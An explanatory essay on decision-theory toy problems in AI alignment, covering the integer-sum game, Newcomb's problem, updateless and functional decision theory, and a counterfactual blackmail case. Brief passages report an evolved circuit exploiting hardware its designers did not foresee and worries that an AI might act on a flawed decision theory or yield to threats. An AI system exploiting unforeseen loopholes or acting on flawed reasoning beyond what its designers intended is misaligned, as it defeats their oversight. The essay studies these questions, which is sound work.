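# What decision-theory toy problems are meant to test in AI alignment, and how to judge whether one matters

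## The integer-sum game and the terms needed to discuss it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure what will follow from them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use it to work out how an artificial agent ought to decide. They test their answers on toy problems, which are small, fully specified decision situations that each isolate one feature of decision-making. In many of these problems, the agent meets a copy of itself or a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. The problems are easy to state, but people have trouble agreeing about them, and those who argue over one sometimes find that they never agreed on what it was meant to test.

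*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a problem of this kind, the integer-sum game, and credits it to Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong. Two players each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. For example, players who write 4 and 3 receive $4 and $3, but if both write 6, neither receives anything.

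A human plays against an artificial agent that can simulate her completely and that chooses by updateless decision theory (UDT), which is defined later. She has only a vague idea of how UDT works, but she has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she settles on 9, the agent will foresee it and its best reply will be 1. (If she chose 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to pick a number that let her earn anything.) She writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so she earns nine times as much as the agent even though it is the better predictor.

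Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, call this result uncomfortable. Because the human can't predict the agent, she gains an advantage like that of moving first. If the agent had been a poor predictor, she would have had no reason to expect choosing 9 to work. Two superintelligent players could presumably settle on 5 each, which is why the puzzle has also been called the "stupid winner paradox".

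In December 2015 a LessWrong user posted the game again, with a smaller version in which the numbers run only to 3, and admitted to not knowing whether any of it was important. In the long dispute that followed, some commenters thought the human won because she was stupid, and others because she had in effect committed herself. They also argued over whether she was a perfect predictor too, since she had correctly foreseen the agent's reply. Well into the dispute, the commenter Lumifer admitted to being confused, asked what framework the problems belonged to, and added, "What is the actual question we're trying to answer?" The replies returned to two fair points, that reasoning about a program differs from running it and that the two players provably behave differently, but they didn't answer Lumifer's question.

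### What a decision theory is

A decision theory is a rule for getting from a description of a choice to a verdict on what to do. The standard version, as Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, sets it out, starts from a list of acts open to the agent and a list of states of the world that lie outside its control. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome. The agent attaches a utility, a number for how good the outcome is by its own lights, to every outcome, and a probability to every state. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

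EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) · u(Oᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢ is an act, Sⱼ a state and Oᵢⱼ the outcome of that act in that state. The agent should choose an act for which this sum is highest. Thoma's own example is a decision whether to live on a boat for a year. If the boat is seaworthy the year is worth 200, if it is not the year is worth 20, and the chance is even, so the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110. Staying at home is worth 100 either way. She should take the boat.

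Thoma distinguishes between using such a theory to guide one's own choices, to judge whether someone else acted rationally, and to interpret behaviour by asking what beliefs and desires would make sense of it. Soares and Fallenstein go further and want a formal procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent inside it, and returns the best act available to that agent. No computer could run this procedure, but it would define a good decision, and practical methods would then try to approximate it.

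The boat example is easy because the probability that the boat is seaworthy stays at one half whichever act Thoma picks. But when the state of the world includes somebody's forecast of the act, it is no longer obvious which probabilities belong in the formula.

### Newcomb's problem, for CDT and for EDT

The classic case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

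| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent cannot change that. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, so the agent does not need to know how accurate the predictor is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it held.

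Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. Here the predictor's accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose that the forecast is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is simply money. Then:

- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

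The first line exceeds the second when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. At 90 per cent accuracy, the first is $900,000 and the second is $101,000. An EDT agent will therefore leave the $1,000 behind even if the forecaster is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, so the lack of perfect predictors is not a good reason to dismiss the problem.

The two theories use the same utilities and facts but differ in how the agent works out what would happen if it did something. An EDT agent conditions its ordinary probabilities on performing the act. For CDT, Soares and Fallenstein describe a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The agent draws the causes and effects as a graph, cuts every arrow leading into its act, sets the act directly, and sees what changes downstream. The forecast is upstream of the act, so setting the act does not change it.

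Researchers call a decision Newcomblike if its outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent's choice that the choice does not cause. The integer-sum game is Newcomblike for the human, who reasons much as a one-boxer does and expects the other party's move to match her own decision. The UDT agent is the predictor. People who know Newcomb's problem easily lose track of this, because that puzzle is about what the predicted party should do, while the complaint about the integer-sum game concerns how the predictor fares.

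### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The other game that comes up constantly is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Defect | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. The CDT argument for taking both boxes has the same form, with a bonus of $1,000 instead of 1. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent is an exact or near copy of oneself, the dispute is over the assumption that p stays fixed.

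### Policies, UDT and FDT

So far the agent has been choosing single acts. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and choosing a policy can give a different answer from choosing an act. AlephNeil's LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* works through an example called Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can predict his behaviour will take him to town only if he would pay on arrival. Being left behind is worth 0, rescue is worth 10, and paying costs 1. Once in town, the traveller gets 10 if he refuses and 9 if he pays, so refusing looks like the better act. But a policy of paying gives him 9 and a policy of refusing gives him 0, because the driver never picks up a traveller who would refuse.

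Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on this basis. A UDT agent chooses the best policy as if it had not yet observed anything, taking into account everything that depends on its own algorithm, and then does what that policy prescribes for its situation. Under UDT, the traveller pays, and the agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm.

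Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed later, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is computed or predicted. An FDT agent also takes one box. UDT has the agent set its observations aside and compare whole policies, while the core definition of FDT specifies only what counts as depending on the agent's choice.

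Both theories rely on logical counterfactuals, a kind of supposition that nobody has fully explained. A fixed algorithm returns only one answer for a given input, so to evaluate the alternatives, the agent has to suppose that the algorithm returned something else, which is like supposing that a sum came out differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, and that this is the main open question for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein had reported the same gap in UDT.

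Given these definitions, the agent's behaviour in the integer-sum game looks odd. An agent that compares whole policies should seemingly prefer to write 5 regardless of what the human writes, because a human who foresaw that policy would write 5 herself. But the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's story follows a particular formal version of UDT, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. The human chose 9 from the agent's reputation alone, without computing what it would do. Her 9 is therefore a fact about the environment, and the best result the agent can prove is that writing 1 earns $1. "UDT" refers both to an informal idea and to several attempts to formalize it, so anyone who says that UDT loses this game should specify which one they mean.

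### Counterexamples

In these discussions, a counterexample is a toy problem in which a decision theory recommends something that seems clearly wrong. Soares and Fallenstein offer one against EDT. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. He asks the agent for $100 million in exactly two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent would pay, and when there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In his message, he explains all this but doesn't say which case holds.

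An EDT agent that gets the message pays, because paying would show that there is no scandal and that the loss is only $100 million. The payment does not affect whether there is a scandal. On the stated odds, an agent disposed to pay loses 0.996 · 100 + 0.004 · 150 = $100.2 million on average, while an agent disposed to refuse loses 0.004 · 150 = $0.6 million. A CDT agent refuses, because it holds the scandal fixed when it compares the two options.

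Few people want to defend the payment. Other cases divide the field, with one side accepting as correct what the other offers as a counterexample. For example, a defender of CDT regards the two-boxer who gets $1,000 as a rational agent whom the predictor set out to reward less. The integer-sum game is even harder to classify, because the agent can get at most $1 once the human has written 9, so its arithmetic was not what went wrong.

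Someone leading a discussion of such a problem should therefore settle these questions in order. What is the problem meant to test? What does each player get, know and do, and when? Which part of an agent's design does the result depend on, and does the result change if the players can simulate each other or prove things about each other? Does a bad result count against the decision theory, or against something else in the set-up? Do the same conditions occur in real AI systems? What do trained systems do when they face the problem?

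## Asking what the problem is supposed to find out

Nobody answered Lumifer's question about the integer-sum game, partly because it has several reasonable answers. Researchers use toy problems to ask at least five things:

- which act is rational for an agent already in the situation
- which agent a designer should build
- what an ideal decision procedure would be, so that practical ones can approximate it
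- how advanced AI systems will in fact decide
- where our concepts of choice and consequence break down

Philosophers have faced a milder form of this difficulty. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) reviews a book in which José Luis Bermúdez asks whether one theory can guide people's choices, help others assess them, and predict and explain them. Someone who builds the decision-maker has more questions than these, and the right answer to a toy problem can depend on which question it is meant to address.

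### A blackmail demand

Soares and Fallenstein describe a problem called Counterfactual Blackmail. As in their counterexample to EDT, an artificial agent trades on the stock market and a researcher can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after he releases it, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million that day. The researcher is very risk averse, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

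Suppose the researcher has released the virus and demanded payment. Someone who asks which act is rational now will compare losing $100 million with losing $150 million or more, and tell the agent to pay. CDT gives this answer, and so does EDT if the agent allows some small chance that the researcher misread it. A refuser would never have received the demand, but that doesn't change the answer, because this agent has received it.

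A designer who writes the agent's code before the researcher reads it should reach the opposite answer. An agent that would pay will face the demand and lose $100 million, while an agent that would refuse will never face it. Even a designer who accepts CDT should build the agent that would refuse, because the designer's choice causes what the researcher later finds in the code.

The designer also needs to know facts that don't matter to an agent already facing the demand. Suppose the virus causes a loss of exactly $150 million, and the researcher reads the code correctly with probability r and releases the virus whenever he expects payment. An agent that pays then loses $100r million on average and one that refuses loses $150(1 − r) million, so refusing is the better design only if r is above 0.6. Or suppose every attacker reads the code perfectly, but a fraction f of them release the virus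 regardless. An agent that refuses then loses $150f million on average and one that pays loses $100 million, so paying is the better design if f is above two-thirds.

It also matters when the designer steps in, as Soares and Fallenstein point out about the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. If a programmer can rewrite one copy after the copying, CDT is right to recommend making that copy defect, because the change won't affect the other. But a programmer writing the algorithm that both copies will run should not make it follow CDT.

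Someone looking for an ideal decision procedure can use the blackmail problem as a test case. The procedure should refuse the perfect predictor but not the attacker who releases the virus regardless, so they need to check it on both cases.

Arguments about rationality can't settle how an advanced AI system would actually respond to blackmail. A system might refuse to pay because its training data contained many stories about standing up to blackmailers, or it might pay because its training had rewarded it for limiting losses. Finding out requires testing the system or having a good theory of what its training produces.

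The problem also raises questions about ordinary concepts, such as what it means to consider refusing. If the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent that would refuse never sees the demand, so it is unclear what an agent reading the demand supposes when it considers refusing. It might suppose that the virus activates and costs it $150 million, or that the researcher foresaw the refusal and never released the virus, even though the agent has proof of the release. It might even wonder whether it is the real agent, because a simulation inside the researcher's computer would read the same message. Someone who studies the problem for these questions can learn a good deal without deciding whether to pay.

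### Judging an act and choosing a design

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that much of the dispute between academic philosophers and the LessWrong community comes from a difference in what they want to know. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, which a LessWrong user posted as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he separates the question of whether an agent should set its observations aside, as updateless decision theory (UDT) does, from the question of whether it should reason causally or evidentially. He thinks the two communities' differences over updatelessness are mostly about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right", but he sees real uncertainty in both communities about causal versus evidential reasoning.

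He argues that causal decision theorists would not recommend building an AI that uses CDT, because building one has bad consequences. He thinks most of them would also agree that they should stop taking the acts they call right if they could. Philosophers express this by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act rational, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent follows. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people not to calculate welfare before every act, because they would calculate badly and others would stop trusting them. Similarly, someone can accept CDT as the criterion and build a machine that follows a different procedure.

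Christiano admits that philosophers don't think much about what to build, so the agreement he describes is largely his guess at what they would concede if pressed. Some researchers at MIRI, the institute where Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper, also reject the division of labour. They hold that a way of deciding is good or bad for the same reasons in a brain as in a machine, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. They add that if someone could copy human minds into computers, a philosopher who defends defection in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma might have to play it. A defender of CDT can reply that this only makes it more useful to bind oneself in advance, and doesn't show that cooperating is rational for someone who hasn't done so.

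*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a diagnosis similar to Christiano's. It proposes that the puzzling verdicts come from something outside decision theory, roughly a reason to cooperate with one's past self, and that they seem much less absurd when explained this way. When blackmailed, the agent can admit that paying is now the better act for it, but refuse because its earlier self would have wanted it to be the kind of agent that refuses. The reframing keeps the LessWrong recommendations but drops the claim that CDT miscalculates the value of the act.

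The philosopher Hilary Greaves made a different complaint to 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. She said nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory with the precision philosophers expect of work on CDT and EDT. (Timeless decision theory is an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's.) She couldn't tell whether there was a genuine competitor to CDT and EDT, or just intriguing ideas that might one day lead to one.

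*MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation among people who know these theories well, gives her some support. In it, researchers from MIRI talked with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had been treating FDT as an updateless version of CDT. Abram Demski of MIRI told him that FDT is a broad framework that may or may not be updateless, and a colleague of Demski's thought the name was meant only for theories like UDT. They differed on this even though FDT already had a published paper. Wolfgang Schwarz and the philosopher William MacAskill have also criticised FDT in detail.

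Greaves's doubt matters most to someone who wants a verdict on which act is rational, or a rule to compare with CDT across many cases. A designer choosing between an agent that pays blackmailers and one that refuses doesn't need a finished theory, because some facts about blackmailers are enough to compare the two. A researcher looking for gaps in our concepts would agree with her that the theories are unfinished.

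### Looking for an ideal procedure

Soares and Fallenstein begin their case for an ideal procedure with an experiment from 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have evolved one on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The search had used something the designers left out of their picture of the problem. A system much more capable than its programmers will meet more situations that they never imagined, so Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in tests is not enough and that someone has to understand why the algorithm would decide well in a situation nobody foresaw.

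They think this requires first defining what deciding well means. In their view, anyone who can't formally state what it means to find the best decision in theory is probably not ready to write heuristics that look for it in practice. EDT doesn't supply that definition. If the agent and its world are deterministic, an accurate description assigns probability zero to every action except one, and probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined.

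Adding some randomness doesn't solve this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes a poor action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays disturb its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has probably been damaged and would need an expensive reset, so EDT may rate that action below the poor one. Conditioning on the action brings in facts about what would cause the agent to take it, which have no bearing on what the action would achieve.

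This purpose also explains why such problems can be unrealistic. Soares and Fallenstein say that extreme cases are useful when the aim is a formal definition. They add that the other player need not be an exact copy of the agent, in reply to the objection that nobody meets an exact copy of themselves. With their payoffs, if the other player matches the agent's move 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2. They also give little weight to the complaint that a two-player game belongs to game theory, because they want a procedure that finds the best action in any setting, whatever the field is called.

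Whether practical systems should approximate an ideal is less clear. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, partly believes that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that a real agent that simply pretends to be one can cause a catastrophe. In the same *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski called this "Scott's Paradox" and took it as a sign that the ideal is the wrong one, since a true standard of rationality should be good guidance for agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. He mentioned logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, as a step in that direction. They have theoretical guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer. If Demski is right, the order of work that Soares and Fallenstein propose is risky unless the ideal accounts for the agent's limits from the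 start.

### Removing confusion

Rob Bensinger writes in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI works on the subject because counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination are confusing, and the confusion shows that people don't fully understand what good reasoning is. The aim, he writes, is not to make sure that advanced systems are "decision-theoretic". Trial and error might produce a machine that reasons well about probabilities even if its makers had never heard of probability theory, as evolution did with humans. But the makers would have trouble telling which designs were promising, predicting how a given design would behave, or finding the root cause of a failure.

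His other comparison is with rocketry. Building a rocket looks nothing like discovering the law of gravitation, but building one is much easier for people who already know that law.

Bensinger also quotes a more mathematical version from Soares. Let f be a function that takes the AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe is if the AI takes that action. The whole AI problem can be thought of as finding an input that makes f large. A theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns reasoning about facts one has not yet computed, would help with the search. Picking the right f requires decision theory, because "if the AI takes that action" has more than one meaning. In the blackmail case, one version of f assigns refusing a value of −150 and another assigns it 0, and searching faster would not help to choose between them.

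Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is more pessimistic about finding a definitive theory, and in 2019 he wrote down what he does and doesn't want from the research. He thinks it is useful for:

- learning about the nature of rationality, and about philosophy itself (for instance, whether people can make real progress in decision theory, and by what kind of thinking), and helping with the problems of normativity, metaethics and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well
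- understanding how AI could go wrong through flawed decision procedures, whether people or AI systems put them there
- making progress on related puzzles, including free will, anthropic reasoning (drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer), logical uncertainty and Bensinger's three examples
- putting human rationality on firmer foundations

He doesn't expect the research to supply a correct decision theory that programmers could use as a specification for a superintelligent AI, or as a target to approximate. He also doesn't expect it to help anyone argue that a particular AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws. He disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein on this, even though he works on the same toy problems and helped to start the line of theory they favour.

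Dai argues that any decision theory people produce might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, such as making commitments too slowly. There is no formal definition of such a flaw, and a proposed definition could be flawed too, so people can only keep looking for flaws. He would rather make sure that an advanced AI can find and fix them by doing philosophy well. He compares this to looking for an algorithm that factors large numbers instead of trying to factor one by hand.

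A critic asked Dai how people could trust an AI to repair itself if they couldn't check it for flaws in the first place. Dai guessed that good philosophical method may be more forgiving of initial errors than decision theory is. People seem to have a rough version of that method that could improve itself, but they don't seem to start with a decision theory that would correct itself in the same way.

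### Describing deciders instead of advising them

In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that decision theory aims to describe how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, not to improve decisions. He thinks the description is useful because it helps explain what people do when their differences from the ideal decider are small enough to ignore. He doesn't think people should copy the ideal decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because of those differences.

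The blackmail problem illustrates his point, although it isn't his example. An agent whose source code is open to inspection gains by being a refuser, because the researcher can see that it is one. A human victim has no source code to show, and if the blackmailer can't tell refusers from payers, refusing after the virus is out will cost her $50 million more than paying and will deter nobody unless other people hear about it.

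Christiano does take practical advice from decision theory. His rule of thumb is to weigh the direct consequences of an act together with the consequences of other people having believed that one would act that way. For example, someone deciding whether to pass on a secret should consider that they would not have heard it if they were known to pass on secrets. He expected more careful analysis to undermine the rule, but the results were closer to the rule than he had expected. However, he attributes only about a third of the variation in such decisions to decision theory, and the rest to complicated facts. This is compatible with much of Weatherson's view, since people can judge character to some extent and real situations are not always far from the ideal case.

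Idealised agents can also serve as a benchmark. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, defends using them as an upper bound on how well anyone could do in a given decision problem. Researchers can limit what the ideal agent knows and measure how much a chart, an explanation or another agent's advice would be worth to it. In Thoma's example of deciding whether to live on a boat, the ideal agent expects 110 if the odds are even that the boat is seaworthy. If a surveyor could tell the agent for certain, it would live on a sound boat and stay at home otherwise, for an average of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 100 = 150. The survey is therefore worth up to 40, however badly real buyers read surveys.

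It is harder to say whether we can learn much about future AI from the ideal agent. In a comment on Bensinger's post, gsastry suggested that MIRI may see the ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. The person gsastry was replying to apparently thought that advanced AI would differ from this picture in important ways, but gsastry was less sure. The analogy supports a modest claim, since Carnot's limit applies to every heat engine but doesn't explain how any particular one works. People had also been running steam engines for about a century before Carnot worked out the limit.

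### Whether the work deserves priority

MIRI made an early case for treating this research as urgent. Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* lists decision theory among the topics needed for "highly reliable agent designs", alongside realistic world models, logical uncertainty and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. They argue that people cannot delegate some of this research to the machines, and that its topics are tractable, uncrowded and focused. Dai has recalled a worry at the time that an AI with the wrong decision theory might give in to threats, lose out to agents that made commitments first, or fail to cooperate with other AI systems.

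Rice and Manheim (2022) describe highly reliable agent designs as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety and sort the case for them into four arguments. The work might produce useful results along the way, remove confusion, allow designers to specify a system precisely, or help predict what advanced systems will do. An objection to one argument may not apply to the others, so it helps to ask which one a critic is addressing.

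*Indirect decision theory* objects that people can leave the work of understanding decision theory to AI systems later. It also doubts that a superintelligent system would simply compute the expected utility of each possible action and take the best, since the system might, for example, have to think about how to think. But the essay accepts that decision theory could help explain how goal-directed behaviour arises from a mixture of heuristics and smaller goal-directed parts. The objection is therefore strongest against the hope of writing a precise specification.

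Defenders answer that delegation is circular if the AI needs a sound decision theory before anyone can trust its conclusions. Yudkowsky has been sceptical of asking an AI to answer a philosophical question that its makers can't answer themselves. Such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, and someone who knew the procedure could probably find the answer without a huge computer. There is also reason to doubt that an AI would fix a faulty decision theory on its own. Yudkowsky has granted that a first advanced system might work well enough with CDT if it had a limited task, thought only about a narrow range of things and couldn't freely modify itself. But he argued that its builders would still need to understand the better theory to know which restrictions keep the system safe.

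Dai wants AI to do the philosophy but isn't confident that it will do it well. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discuss whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether these systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, an AI could become powerful enough to act on a mistaken decision theory before it can recognize the mistake.

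A simpler objection is that other research might deserve the effort more. A critic pointed out to Dai that several of his reasons for studying decision theory would also justify many other kinds of research, some with more direct uses in AI safety. Dai replied that he had been explaining why decision theory still interested him, not arguing that it deserved more effort than other work. It did seem to him more tractable than some other problems, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience, because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to recognise. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could count against this.

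Some researchers take a middle view. They think people need to know the basics of decision theory to predict, for example, what many copies of one AI will do when they try to coordinate, but that inventing better theories adds little. Others reply that clever people still disagree about these supposed basics, which have no agreed formal statement, and that extreme cases are often easier to analyse than everyday ones.

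The objections weaken the claim that AI developers must find the correct decision theory first, a claim that Dai doesn't accept either. They weaken Bensinger's claim about confusion less, but that claim is harder to check because he supports it mainly with analogies. It would be more persuasive with an example of an AI system that somebody designed or repaired differently because of a toy problem.

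### Recognising a discussion at cross purposes

A common sign that people are answering different questions is that they agree on all the arithmetic but disagree on the answer. Another is that the time of the choice keeps shifting, with one speaker starting from when the demand arrives and the other from when the code is written. The remarks below could all come up in one conversation about the blackmail problem.

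| Remark | Question behind it | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| "The virus is out, so it should pay." | Which act is rational now? | The losses from each act, given what the agent knows |
| "A refuser never gets the demand." | Which agent should one build? | Average losses of payers and refusers across the blackmailers they would meet |
| "What general rule would tell it to refuse?" | What is the ideal procedure? | A rule that also handles other cases well |
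| "No real system would reason like that." | How will AI systems decide? | Tests, or a theory of what training produces |
| "What does 'if it refused' mean here?" | Where do our concepts fail? | An account of what the agent should suppose |

The words "rational", "should" and "wins" can hide the difference. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, question what they describe as a widespread feeling in their community that one can choose between decision theories by picking the one that gets the most utility. In the blackmail problem, whether payers or refusers win depends on which agents you count. Payers do better among agents that have received the demand, but refusers do better among all the agents whose code the researcher has read.

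A moderator can ask each side to answer the other's question. If the defender of paying agrees to build a refuser, and the defender of refusing agrees that an agent already facing the virus loses less by paying, they may disagree only about which of these facts should determine what counts as "rational". If they still disagree about what would happen to a refuser, they have a substantive disagreement about the blackmailer or about what to hold fixed when supposing that the agent refuses.

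The LessWrong argument about the integer-sum game would have benefited from this treatment. If the human has already written 9, the agent should write 1, but that doesn't settle which agent to send into the game. Suppose the human always writes 9 against an agent that simulates her. Against an agent that always writes 5, suppose she learns of its policy with probability s and then writes 5, and otherwise writes 9. The agent that always writes 5 earns 5s on average and the simulating agent earns 1, so always writing 5 is the better design when s is above 0.2. For Dai, the game would be more useful as an example of a failure he worries about, in which an AI simulates another party so thoroughly that the other party has a reason to commit first to a deal that favours itself.

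## Writing out the payoffs, information and timing

Whether always writing 5 beats simulating the human depended on s, the chance that she learns she is facing a fixed 5. The story of the integer-sum game gives no value for s, because it leaves out what the human would do against a different agent. Two people who assume different things about this will disagree about the game, possibly without noticing why. Before arguing over a toy problem, it helps to write down the options, the payoffs, what each player knows, who predicts whom and how accurately, and when each choice becomes fixed.

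| | What the story states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Each player writes one integer from 0 to 10 | Whether players may randomise |
| Payoffs | Each gets their own number in dollars if the sum is 10 or less, otherwise nothing | Whether they care about anything except their own dollars |
| Knowledge | The human has heard that the agent predicts very well | What she would do against another kind of agent |
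| Prediction | The agent can simulate her completely | How reliable her own expectations about the agent are |
| Timing | The agent makes its forecast before it writes | Whether she writes before or after the agent, and whether she could still change her mind |

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a December 2015 LessWrong post by the user Gram_Stone, made the knowledge row more precise: one player predicts perfectly, and the other knows it. The post left the rest open, and much of the argument in the comments was about those gaps.

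### Which pairs of numbers are stable

Suppose first that nobody predicts anybody and both players write at the same time. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. It is a pure equilibrium if both players write a definite number instead of randomising.

If the other player writes a number n below 10, the best reply is 10 − n, because a lower number leaves money unclaimed and a higher one earns nothing. If the other player writes 10, every reply earns nothing. It follows that:

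- If the sum is below 10, either player could gain by writing a higher number, so the pair is not an equilibrium.
- If the sum is exactly 10, neither player can gain by changing, so every such pair is an equilibrium.
- If the sum is above 10, both get nothing. A player facing a number below 10 could switch to a lower number and earn something, so the pair is an equilibrium only if both wrote 10.

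This makes twelve pure equilibria, which are the eleven pairs that sum to 10, plus 10 against 10. In the nine that don't include 0 or 10, such as 5 against 5 and 9 against 1, each player would lose money by changing only their own number. Someone who dislikes the human's $9 therefore can't complain that either player replied badly to the other's number.

### How moving first, or being predicted, selects a pair

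Now suppose the human writes her number, shows it to the agent and leaves the room. The agent's best reply to any number m below 10 is 10 − m, so she can choose the equilibrium. She does best by writing 9, which leaves the agent a choice between $1 and nothing.

A demand of 10 gives the agent no reason to write 0, and it is worth more to her than a sure $9 only if she thinks the agent is more than 90 per cent likely to write 0. So 9 is the largest demand that gives the agent a strict reason to give way. The limit is 9 because the players write whole dollars. If they could write cents, she could demand $9.99.

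A perfect forecast gives the agent the same information as seeing the number. The outcome is also the same, because the agent's number depends on hers, not the other way around. But the order of events can affect how she should reason. If she writes on Monday and the agent replies on Tuesday, her number causes the agent's, so she should write 9 even under causal decision theory (CDT).

Suppose instead that the agent studies her and writes its number on Monday, and she writes hers on Tuesday. Under CDT, she now treats the agent's number as fixed. If she is sure she will write 5, she must think the agent foresaw this and wrote 5, and her best reply to a 5 is 5. The same reasoning supports any number from 1 to 9 that she already expects to write, so CDT gives her no reason to move from 5 to 9. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does give her a reason, because she would get $9 conditional on writing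 9 and $5 conditional on writing 5.

### The smaller game and Chicken

In Gram_Stone's smaller version, the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the sum must not exceed 3. Leaving out 0 and 3, the payoffs are:

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Write 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Gram_Stone presented the game as a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with writing 1 as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting. A commenter, roystngr, objected that in a Prisoner's Dilemma defecting pays more whatever the other player does, whereas here the best reply to a 2 is a 1. He thought the game was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, a driver who swerves loses face, and both crash if neither swerves. In Chicken too, each player does better to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight.

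Another commenter pointed out that the match isn't exact. A driver who swerves would like the other driver to swerve as well, but a player who writes 1 gets $1 either way. The payoffs to one player show the difference, with "firm" standing for defecting, driving straight on or writing 2:

| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Smaller integer game |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am firm, the other gives way | 3 | Best | 2 |
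| Both give way | 2 | Second best | 1 |
| I give way, the other is firm | 0 | Third best | 1 |
| Both are firm | 1 | Worst | 0 |

The label matters because the human's trick would fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a predictor that maximized only its own payoff would defect whatever it predicted she would do. She would therefore gain nothing from being predictable.

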